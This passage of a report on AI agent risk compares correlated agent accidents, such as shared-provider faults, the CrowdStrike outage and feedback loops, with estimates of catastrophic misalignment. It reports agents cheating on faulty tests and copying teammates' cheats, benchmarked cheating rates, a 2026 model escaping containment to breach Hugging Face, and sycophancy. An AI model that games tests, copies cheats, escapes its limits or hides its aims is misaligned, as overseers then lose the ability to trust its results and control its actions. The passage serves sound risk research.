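Researchers can instead break a possible catastrophe into steps and estimate each one. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends this approach because there is little historical data on advanced AI, and its behaviour in a laboratory may not carry over to other settings. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. It estimates the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes a year, the chance of success and the damage per attack, then combines the estimates in a simulation.

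Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would change each number for one kind of attack. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues could start with records of real attacks carried out without AI, but catastrophic misalignment has no such record, so nearly every step would rest on experiments and judgement.

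## When one fault causes many accidents at once

The estimates so far have mostly treated agent accidents as separate events. But when many agents share a model, a tool or a cloud service, one fault can cause accidents for thousands of users on the same day. Insurers call this accumulation risk. Ordinary accidents can therefore add up to a catastrophe even if each loss is modest and no agent has the wrong aims.

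Reaching the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe would take 100 million accidents at $1,000 each, 1 million at $100,000 each, or 10,000 at $10 million each.

### How a small correlation changes the total

Suppose n users each have a yearly loss with standard deviation σ, and the losses of any two users have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one user's loss tells us nothing about another's, at least on average, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall together. The variance of the total is the sum of n individual variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ²:

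variance of total = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 10,000 users and a correlation of only 0.01, the part in square brackets is about 101. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is about ten times as large as it would be with independent losses.

Suppose each of the 10,000 users has a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000. The expected total is $10 million whatever the correlation, but the standard deviation is about $1 million if the losses are independent and $10 million if ρ is 0.01. With a million users, the standard deviation would fall from about 10% to 1% of the expected total for independent losses but stay at about 100% for correlated ones.

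Insurers usually limit correlated losses by covering customers in different regions and industries. That works for hurricanes, but flaws in widely used AI models could cause losses across sectors and countries at once, according to a white paper by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, described in Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.

The formula gives the spread of the total but not the worst case. In the example, a correlation of 0.01 could mean that half of all years have no accidents and the other half have a 2% accident rate, with each bad year costing about $20 million. It could also mean that accidents are independent except for a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that a shared fault hits every user and costs $1 billion. The standard deviation is about $10 million either way. Analysts therefore need to estimate ρ and also describe specific shared faults.

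Nobody has measured ρ for losses from agent accidents, but *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the correlation between agents' errors on 50 forecasting questions. It was 0.68 for agents running on the same model. Dividing the number of agents by the bracket in the formula gives the equivalent number of independent agents, so ten of these agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The correlation between losses should be much lower for agents at different companies, because they do different work, whereas the agents in the paper all answered the same questions.

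Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than if their errors were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the reliability gain that independent errors would have allowed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than by chance. A company that uses a second model to check the first may therefore have less protection than it expects.

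### The CrowdStrike outage

The best precedent is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, although it did not directly involve AI. A faulty update disabled about 8.5 million devices, according to *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026). Trout and colleagues cite US losses in the tens of billions of dollars.

If the US loss was $30 billion, for example, it came to at least $3,500 per disabled US device, since some of the 8.5 million disabled devices were in other countries. That is not much more than the $2,370 one developer lost when a coding agent chose an oversized database. At the same cost per device, an outage would have to disable about 28 million devices to cause $100 billion in losses. The loss estimate is too vague to say precisely how close the CrowdStrike outage came to the $100 billion threshold.

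Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* reports that a second recent case, an outage at a major technology provider in November 2025, cost an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion. Two events are too few to give a reliable yearly rate, but they happened only 16 months apart, so losses of this size from shared technology do not seem extremely rare.

### Faulty updates and failed providers

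An AI provider can change the behaviour of every agent that runs on a model by updating that model. In 2025, OpenAI made its model GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after many users found it sycophantic. Trout and colleagues cite this case and note that employees, by contrast, don't all receive the same update at once. GPT-4o's problem mostly affected chatbot users, but an update that made agents more careless about deleting files would spread in the same way.

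The illustrative year above assumed about 270 million agent tasks a day. Suppose one provider's models handle a third of them, and an update raises the accident rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the provider reverses the update after a week, the models will have caused about 630,000 accidents, or $630 million in harm at $1,000 each. For the same week to cost $100 billion, about one task in six would have to end in an accident, and people would notice long before the week was over.

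A fault could do more damage if it caused silent errors. If the fault in this example stayed hidden for a year, the loss would be about $33 billion. Losses could also reach $100 billion quickly if a fault affected agents that move large sums or help run power grids, because each accident could cost millions.

A provider's models can also become unavailable. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists two possible causes besides a faulty update: a security flaw in the systems that run the model, and a regulator's order to withdraw it. Wind speed helps insurers predict the damage from a hurricane, but Leung and colleagues see no obvious equivalent measure for a failed model.

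An outage mostly stops agents from working rather than causing them to make mistakes, so the resulting losses are not agent accidents in the sense used here. LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), a press release from the insurer Allianz, has a separate category for cases where reliance on AI makes an unrelated problem last longer or cost more. Analysts should likewise list losses from agents being unavailable separately from losses caused by their mistakes.

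### How concentrated the providers are

According to Trout and colleagues, three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) account for over 80% of deployments of foundation models, the general-purpose models that agents are built on. Three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that agents use.

The three companies behind the 80% figure run separate models, so the figure doesn't mean that one fault would hit 80% of users. Suppose the three split that 80% equally, many small providers share the remaining 20%, and ρ is 0.01 between customers of the same provider and zero otherwise. About 21% of all pairs of users would then share one of the three providers, so the average correlation would be about 0.002. For 10,000 users, the standard deviation would be 4.7 times what it would be if accidents were independent. If a single provider had the whole 80%, it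 would be about eight times the independent value.

Trout and colleagues also say that nobody systematically tracks what percentage of deployed agents rely on the same three providers. The 80% figure is a reasonable sign of concentration, but without that tracking, it may not match those providers' share of agent activity, especially activity that could cause expensive accidents.

Agents from separate providers may also share a weakness. Cueto describes a report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen that uses "concentration" for dependence on a common provider. It uses "correlation" for systems that fail in the same way because they share data, design or decision logic. The researchers based their framework on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich executives, so it helps identify possible causes but does not measure how likely they are.

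### Agents that react to one another

Accidents can also accumulate without a faulty model or a failed provider. Suppose thousands of companies use purchasing agents that read the same report of a shortage, and each agent orders extra stock. The orders make the shortage worse, so the agents order more. Each order might be sensible by itself, but together they could empty warehouses and drive up prices.

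Trout and colleagues compare such feedback loops to bank runs and to the "flash crashes" that trading algorithms have caused. They also describe a small case from early 2023, in which people prompted Microsoft's Bing Chat to act "evil" and posted its replies online. The chatbot then found those posts during later conversations, which made the behaviour easier to trigger.

There isn't enough evidence to estimate how often a serious feedback loop would occur. Trout and colleagues expect that no more than 50 people worldwide study failures among interacting agents full-time. Data from quiet periods would also be a poor guide, because the correlation between agents' losses could stay near zero for months and then jump when a feedback loop begins.

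### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the clearest experimental evidence that agents copy bad behaviour. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid preregistered each experiment, fixing the design, main outcome and predictions before running it.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions banned tricks for passing the tests and required the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore cheated. Of the agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when working alone.

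Other agents worked in teams and could read a file of their teammates' earlier code, each piece labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. If half of a company's teams had an accepted cheat on file and the other half had only honest work, these rates would imply a correlation of about 0.81 between one agent cheating and a teammate cheating.

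Rejecting the cheats only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the system had accepted a cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any labels. One agent in each network had orders to cheat in every round. On the first of two problems, cheating rose from 11% of agents to 30% over three further rounds when the honest agents gave no warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Apart from the planted cheaters, Vaid did not randomise which agents had a cheating neighbour, so differences between problems may explain part of that gap.

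The results also varied a lot between tasks and models. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

These experiments measured cheating rather than financial loss. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The agents also broke an explicit rule, so an analyst might class the behaviour as misalignment rather than an accident. But honest errors can spread in a similar way, for example when agents copy flawed code already in a project. Agents can copy only work they can see, so copied faults are more likely to spread through one company than across an economy, unless many companies use the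 same code library or shared memory.

### Reasons to think the risk is still low

No fault in AI models has yet caused a major loss for many companies at once. Leung and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that no such event had forced governments and insurers to create a joint scheme. Trout and colleagues report that attacks able to affect nearly all agents have so far occurred only in demonstrations. LiveNews.co.nz reports that AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers in Allianz's claims data.

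Trout and colleagues give several reasons why a shared fault might do limited damage. Providers run several families of models that fail in different ways, and most developers of AI applications keep a backup with another provider. Providers also fix faults quickly and replace much of the technology every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to cause losses.

Backups are most useful when a provider visibly fails. If a model starts making more mistakes without an obvious failure, the customer has no signal to switch. Frequent updates remove old flaws but can also introduce new ones. On claims data, Allianz's *AI Risk* cautions that AI's role in a loss is often hard to prove and that losses tend to lag behind adoption. Allianz has a commercial interest in that warning because it sells insurance, but both points are plausible.

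The lack of a major event is also weak evidence, since agents have been in wide use for only a few years. Some insurers are cautious enough to exclude widespread events. In Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a thousand losses at once from the same failure.

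The yearly risk of a $100 billion agent accident is therefore probably low today, but no data support a precise figure. The risk is likely to grow as companies give agents more control over payments and infrastructure.

### Where shared faults belong in the comparison

Correlation by itself does not change the expected loss, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The problem is that accident rates come from ordinary years, which contain no large shared fault. An analyst should therefore add the missing events:

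expected yearly accident loss = routine losses + (yearly probability × loss) for each type of shared fault

Suppose routine losses are $1 billion a year, the middle case in the earlier estimate. A 10% yearly chance of a $30 billion shared fault would add $3 billion to the expected annual loss, and a 1% chance of a $100 billion one would add $1 billion. These probabilities are invented, but they show that a fault absent from most years' records could cost more on average than all routine accidents combined. The net cost should again exclude shared faults that would happen without agents, such as the CrowdStrike outage.

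The analyst should also group losses by cause. An analyst who counted the CrowdStrike outage as 8.5 million separate losses of a few thousand dollars each would class each one as small, and the outage would not appear in the record of large events.

A comparison that treats all accidents as small therefore underestimates the harm from accidents and can overestimate the harm from misalignment. If experts put the yearly chance of any AI catastrophe at 1%, and shared faults account for a fifth of that (again, invented figures), the chance of a catastrophe from other causes, including misalignment and misuse, is 0.8%.

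## Estimating the probability of catastrophic misalignment

Misaligned agents have never caused a catastrophe, but the record is too short to reveal much about the risk. Suppose agents have been in wide use for three years and the yearly probability of a catastrophe, p, has stayed constant. The chance of three years without one is (1 − p)³. The largest p that gives such a record at least a 5% chance is:

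1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 63%

At 95% confidence, history rules out only yearly probabilities of catastrophic misalignment above 63%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

The lack of a catastrophe so far also does little to show which serious estimates are more accurate. Someone who initially considered yearly risks of 4% and 0.04% equally likely would still assign a 47% probability to the higher figure after three years without a catastrophe. Agents also became much more capable during those years, so the safety record of earlier agents is weak evidence about current ones.

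Analysts therefore use indirect methods. They break the path to catastrophe into steps, survey experts, build scenario models or examine particular AI systems.

### Multiplying conditional steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith asked how likely it was that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070, and split the question into six steps. He estimated the probability of each step assuming that all the earlier steps had happened.

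| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their own situation | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
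| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

For a comparison with accidents, the fourth step matters more than the last, because damage of $1 trillion is ten times the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe. Carlsmith's original probabilities for the first four steps multiply to 13.5%, so on those figures the chance of a catastrophe in this sense is at least that high.

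The steps make it easy to update the estimate. An analyst who thinks today's agents already satisfy the first two steps can set both to 100%, which raises the six-step total to about 10% and the four-step total to 26%.

The method is weak because moderate disagreements about each step multiply into large disagreements about the total. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, six at 80% give 26%, and six at 50% give 1.6%. Reviewers who assigned their own probabilities to Carlsmith's steps reached totals from far below 0.01% to more than 75%.

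People also find it hard to estimate conditional probabilities. To judge the fifth step, one has to imagine that AI systems have already done $1 trillion in damage and then ask what happens next. Someone who keeps picturing today's world will probably choose too low a number, and repeating this error at several steps makes the product much too low. The method can also miss routes to catastrophe that skip a step. On the other hand, the estimate can be too high, because a detailed story can make each step seem more plausible than it is.

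### What 272 experts estimated

In Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study, which ran from September to November 2025, 272 experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm by a much nearer date, late 2030. They rated only the risks they knew about, and 125 of them listed expertise in misalignment.

The table gives the panel's average probabilities for some of the 24 risks, with and without pragmatic measures to reduce them.

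| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. With them, only five remained above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

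The category closest to catastrophic accidents is "lack of capability or robustness", which covers AI systems that fail to work reliably. The study's text does not give a percentage for this category. But with pragmatic measures, every risk scored at least 5% and only the five just listed exceeded 10%, so the category's figure must be between 5% and about 10%. Misalignment's 9% could therefore be anywhere from slightly lower than that figure to nearly twice as high.

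This is the most direct comparison available, and it suggests that misalignment is not the only AI risk that could be catastrophic. One expert thought that unreliable AI could cause a catastrophe if fragile components supported national infrastructure or defence systems that had no backup. The study's category covers all AI, with no separate figure for agents.

The experts' comments also show how much the two categories overlap. To justify a rating for misalignment, one expert described a coding agent that deleted a table from a live database, and imagined the same happening to a national database of airline passengers. Under this report's definitions, both could be accidents. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines the misalignment category as AI that acts against human goals or ethical standards, which is broad enough to include such a case.

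Other experts had very different events in mind. One expected that by 2030 models would complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, which would let a misaligned agent carry out long attacks on infrastructure. Another expected many narrow agents to cause smaller harms, with no single superintelligent system. Some doubted that AI has goals of its own.

Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophic outcomes are, and that misalignment was among the risks with especially strong disagreement. The average doesn't show this disagreement. If a third of the experts gave misalignment a 45% chance of catastrophe and the rest gave it 3%, the average would be 17%, even though most of the panel thought the risk was small.

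The panel's average may also be higher than that of AI experts in general, because people who worry about a risk are more likely to study it and to answer questions about it. Panel members specialised in AI risk, and some had nominated themselves. The team invited 826 people through its database and referrals, and 163 completed the survey. Panel members did not need a record of accurate forecasting.

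### Why every risk scored at least 5%

Even with pragmatic measures, all 24 risks scored at least 5%, including exposure to toxic content and AI that works worse for some groups than others. A reader who finds those scores implausibly high has reason to doubt the 9% for misalignment too.

This is partly because the top severity level is broad. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, experts had to consider ten types of harm and rate each risk by the highest level it reached on any of them. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic without killing anyone, if it caused a global loss of privacy or a worldwide collapse of trust.

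Survey respondents estimated how likely a given risk was to cause each level of harm over five years, and the harm did not have to come from a single event. Losses of $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion in that time. One expert on discrimination doubted that pragmatic measures could keep losses below $20 billion a year, and may therefore have counted ordinary, recurring harm as a catastrophe. An analyst who used such an estimate alongside the yearly accident total would count some losses twice.

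The answer format may have raised the lowest scores further. Experts divided 100 points among five severity levels, and people given such a task tend to assign some points to every option. An expert who put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand would have to assign it a tenth of a point.

If these features of the survey added 5 percentage points to every score, the corrected estimate for misalignment would fall from 17% to 12% without new measures and from 9% to 4% with them. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, and it may differ between risks. The survey's ranking of the risks is probably more reliable than its individual estimates.

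Combining the estimates for individual risks would add further error because the categories overlap. If the risks were independent, 18 at 10% and six at 5% would imply an 89% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. If every catastrophe also counted as one from dangerous capabilities, the chance would be only 21.5%. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers themselves warn against combining the figures.

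### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but these use a much stricter threshold of 800 million deaths. They also cover every way AI might kill that many people, including misuse.

The difference in thresholds could explain most of the gap. If deaths from AI catastrophes follow a Pareto distribution with tail index α, an event with at least 800 million deaths is 800^α times rarer than one with at least 1 million. Getting from 17% to 0.35% would require a tail index of about 0.6, and getting to 0.01% would require about 1.1. These values are close to those researchers have found for cyber and operational losses. The two sets of estimates could therefore be compatible, although nobody knows whether deaths from AI would follow such a curve.

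Some of the gap probably also comes from differences between types of forecasters. Research cited by Saeri and colleagues finds that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, who have unusually good records on questions that resolve within a few years. Their forecasting skill may not carry over to an unprecedented event, and the experts' knowledge of AI may not make their probabilities accurate. The largest of these forecasting tournaments also took place in 2022, before AI agents were in wide use, so its participants had much less evidence.

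Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with estimates from forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. This is loose agreement, since an estimate ten times lower than 17% would be 1.7%. One platform question they cite is whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That question sets a lower threshold for deaths than the Delphi study but a higher one for financial losses.

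The next table converts the estimates to yearly probabilities, assuming constant risk over 49 years for Carlsmith's estimates and over eight years for the tournaments'.

| Estimate | Outcome | Probability over the period | Yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, no new measures | Catastrophic harm from misalignment by 2030 | 17% | 3.7% |
| Delphi study, pragmatic measures | The same | 9% | 1.9% |
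| Carlsmith, first four steps | More than $1 trillion in damage by 2070 | 13.5% | 0.3% |
| Carlsmith, all six steps | Permanent loss of human power by 2070 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Tournaments, highest | 800 million deaths from AI by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.04% |
| Tournaments, lowest | The same | 0.01% | 0.001% |

The highest yearly figure is about 3,000 times the lowest, partly because the estimates cover different outcomes, from a $100 billion loss to the death of a tenth of humanity. An analyst must therefore pair each probability with a loss of matching size. For example, multiplying the Delphi study's 17% by the loss from human extinction would give a much higher expected loss than the panel's own views imply.

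Most of these forecasters presumably expect the danger to grow as systems improve. If it does, the yearly equivalent is too high for the start of the period and too low for the end.

### Scenario models

A survey that asks for one number leaves each expert to imagine a path to catastrophe. Scenario models write the path down first. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a procedure developed at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk management. It has six steps:

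1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the risk as a whole.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate. These are how often the chain of events begins, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm results.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as benchmark scores, that should be related to those quantities.
5. Ask experts how much a model with given scores would change each quantity.
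6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each quantity at random thousands of times and records the resulting losses.

Experts give a most likely value and a range for each quantity instead of a single number. The result can be a claim such as "there is a 5% chance that yearly damage exceeds $10 billion" (an invented example), which a regulator could compare with a fixed limit. Aviation already has such limits. Murray and colleagues note that US rules require failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely to occur less than once per billion flight hours.

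The method is meant to cover loss of control, but the team has tested it mainly on cyberattacks. For misalignment, the third step gives a baseline of zero, so experts can't estimate a new model's risk as a multiple of the baseline. They have to estimate the whole probability directly, much as Carlsmith did.

The steps also depend on one another, and Touzet and colleagues point out that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook this. In an example with invented numbers, a catastrophe requires an agent to develop an unintended aim, hide it, gain access to important systems and defeat attempts to stop it. The estimate for each step is about 10%, but the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 33%.

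If errors in the four estimates are independent, an overestimate at one step tends to offset an underestimate at another, and their product is most likely between 0.001% and 0.1%, with an average of about 0.03%. But an agent that is better than expected at hiding its aims would probably also be better at gaining access and avoiding shutdown. If all four estimates are wrong in the same direction and to the same degree, the upper end of the range rises to about 1.2% and the average to about 0.5%. This makes the expected loss from a catastrophe about 17 times higher, even though the typical values for each step are unchanged.

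Few people understand both AI and the relevant field, so Murray and colleagues also explore using AI models as estimators, after checking the models' answers against those of human experts. This would be problematic for estimating misalignment risk, since a misaligned model might give a misleading estimate of its own danger.

Even models of misuse are hard to check because, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, there are few data on harm that AI has caused. They note that biological weapons are a partial exception, since the absence of recent attacks sets an upper limit on the risk. The equivalent limit for misaligned agents is the 63% a year calculated above, which is too high to test any serious model. A scenario model of misalignment can therefore help people find the step they disagree about, but there is currently no way to confirm its final number.

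### Developers' reports and outside reviews

AI developers have information that survey respondents lack, including test results for unreleased models and logs of how their own staff use agents. Some now publish reports on the risk from particular models. In 2025, Anthropic released its first report on whether one of its models might sabotage people's work, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. The argument relied on evidence that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and was not capable enough to carry out complex sabotage unnoticed.

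An expected-loss formula needs a numerical probability, not a description such as "very low". That phrase could mean one in 1,000 or one in a million, a 1,000-fold difference in expected loss. A report on one model also omits the risk from other models, which is most of the total risk. If ten developers each released three models a year, and each model had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe (invented figures), the probability of at least one catastrophe from a year's models would be about 3%.

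An argument based on limited capability also stops holding as models improve. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had understated the acceleration.

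Days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones.

METR's findings mean that evidence about a model goes out of date sooner and that developers have less time to correct a problem before the next model arrives. They do not give a probability of catastrophe, since faster progress could also speed up safety research. METR also found an error that understated the pace of change, which shows why outside access is valuable. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster, so other researchers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

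### Escapes and cheating as precursors

Nuclear regulators do estimate the probability of a disaster from smaller events. When a safety pump fails at a reactor, for example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a model of the plant to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. Such an event is a precursor, meaning that it shares part of the causal path to a catastrophe. In its simplest form, the calculation for AI would be:

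yearly probability of catastrophe ≈ precursors per year × probability that one leads to a catastrophe

Incidents disclosed in 2026, in which AI models left their test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems, are serious candidates for the first term. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mentions that in July an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached Hugging Face. This is apparently the attack by about 700 agents in Wang and colleagues' catalogue. There are no reports of lasting damage.

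The escape is important evidence because many scenarios of lost control require an agent to get past the limits its developers set and act on systems it has no permission to use. The case shows that this can happen in practice, but not that the agents had a lasting aim of their own. They came from a security test, so they may have been pursuing an assigned task where nobody wanted them to. There is also no evidence that they gathered resources for later use or resisted being shut down.

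The security company Gray Swan measures a much more common kind of misbehaviour, cheating on tasks, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026). Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

There is no accepted formula for converting any of these figures into a probability of catastrophe, because nobody knows how likely an escape is to lead to one. Suppose there were 100 escapes a year. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a catastrophe, the yearly probability would be 0.01%. If each had a one-in-1,000 chance, it would be almost 10%. Engineers can estimate the equivalent chance for a reactor because they know which safeguards remain after a failure and how often each one fails. For an escaped agent, the remaining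 safeguards include its own limited abilities, the security of outside systems and the speed of the human response, and all three change from one model to the next.

Cheating rates also don't measure how much harm a model could do. A capable agent that rarely misbehaves could do more harm than a weaker one that often does. Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating rate is nearly 80 times that of GPT-6.2 Astra, but it may not be 80 times as dangerous, because GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available. The rates depend on which scenarios the testers chose, and a model might behave better when it recognises a test.

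An agent can cheat without wanting anything beyond a passing grade. Cheating rates would measure catastrophic risk only if the tendency behind small cheats also led agents to deceive people over months or seize control of important systems. That may be true, since both involve putting an outcome above the rules, but no experiment has established it. Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model rather than its output, and the same is true of cheating rates. They can reasonably change the estimate for one step in the model, such as the chance that an agent breaks a rule that gets in its way.

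### The sceptical case

Sceptics think the argument for catastrophic misalignment has gaps that no survey can fill. In outline, the argument is that developers will build agents with long-term goals, that training will not reliably produce the goals people intended, and that almost any long-term goal gives an agent a reason to gain resources and avoid being shut down. On this argument, a sufficiently capable agent would then come into conflict with people and win.

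One gap concerns long-term goals, since Katja Grace argued in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that useful AI systems might have only weak or short-term ones. For example, an agent that wants to finish a report by the end of the day has little reason to seek world power. One of the Delphi experts went further and attributed the harm to human values in the model rather than to any goals the AI has of its own.

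Defenders of the argument reply that if an agent consistently acts to bring about an outcome and works around obstacles, the consequences are the same whether or not it "really" wants anything. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to build agents that can pursue a task for weeks. This reply shows that dangerous goals are possible and perhaps profitable, but not that they will extend beyond the assigned task.

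Grace also questioned whether slightly wrong goals would be disastrous, because people's values differ and most people still manage to live together. The usual response is that people can restrain one another because they have roughly equal power, but they might not be able to restrain a far more capable AI system. This response is stronger if one system could get far ahead of both people and other AI systems. If many systems have similar abilities, they might keep one another in check, although agents in Vaid's experiments copied their teammates' cheating, which is a reason not to rely on this.

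Writers also disagree about how training shapes goals. Some argue that far more goals would lead an agent to fake good behaviour during training than would lead to real good behaviour, so a well-behaved model is probably faking. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected this in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They pointed out that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks only memorise their training data, since far more networks fit the data by memorising than by learning a general pattern. Yet trained networks usually do well on new examples. This is a strong objection to simple counting, but it doesn't rule out other evidence of misalignment. Training does sometimes produce behaviour that developers reject, as the cheating rates show.

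Sceptics also expect misaligned agents to cause small harms first, which would let developers correct the problem before it becomes catastrophic. The escape in July 2026 fits this expectation, since people found out about it and no lasting damage followed. But a correction may remove the visible behaviour without removing its cause, and an agent capable of causing a catastrophe might also be able to hide its early failures. Several Delphi experts added that competition pushes companies to release systems even when they know about problems.

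These disputes correspond to the third, fourth and fifth of Carlsmith's steps. A sceptic who gives each of these steps 10% and keeps Carlsmith's other numbers gets a 0.05% chance of permanent human disempowerment by 2070. Someone who finds the replies convincing and gives each step 90% gets 36%. Both sets of numbers are consistent with what has happened so far.

For an agent catastrophe above the $100 billion threshold, the Delphi study's 3.7% a year is probably too high, because experts in the survey could count gradual and intangible harm. The tournament figures are probably too low, because they are for events that kill hundreds of millions of people. A probability of 0.1% to 1% a year is a reasonable central range, but it is based on judgement. Any comparison with accident losses should also be run with probabilities at least ten times lower and several times higher.

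## Valuing a catastrophe and finding the break-even probability

To compare a catastrophe with a year of accidents, an analyst has to estimate the monetary value of deaths and lost economic activity, because neither has a recorded cost.

To value deaths, analysts usually use the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people pay or accept for small changes in their risk of dying. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that raises their yearly chance of death by 1 in 10,000. Together they accept $10 million for one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. US government agencies use figures of about that size or higher (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*). The figure is a price for small risks shared among many people, not the amount one person would accept for certain death.

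Another measure is lost output. With US output at about $85,000 per person a year, someone with 40 working years left would produce about $3.4 million, a third of the value of a statistical life. By this measure, a retired person's death would count for almost nothing. Adding victims' lost earnings to the value of their lives would count those earnings twice, because the price people put on staying alive already includes what they would earn and spend. Output that survivors lose is a separate cost and belongs in the total.

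The value placed on lives affects some estimates of a disaster's cost much more than others. The US loss from the September 11 attacks, roughly $150 billion in 2026 dollars, includes about $4.7 million per death, and using $10 million instead would raise the total by only about a tenth. For COVID-19, Trout and colleagues cite an estimate of $20 trillion in US losses, also in 2026 dollars. By Jones's count, COVID-19 killed 1.3 million people in the United States, which at $10 million each is $13 trillion. The fall in economic activity that Jones cites, nearly 4% of GDP, is only about $1 trillion. An estimate of the pandemic's cost therefore depends mostly on the value assigned to lives.

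### Where the prices break down

The value of a statistical life works poorly for large risks. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person. Avoiding a 50% risk would be worth $5 million, which hardly anyone could pay. Multiplying $10 million by the world's 8 billion people gives $80 quadrillion, or hundreds of years of world output. No one could spend that sum, so it can only express how bad the outcome would be.

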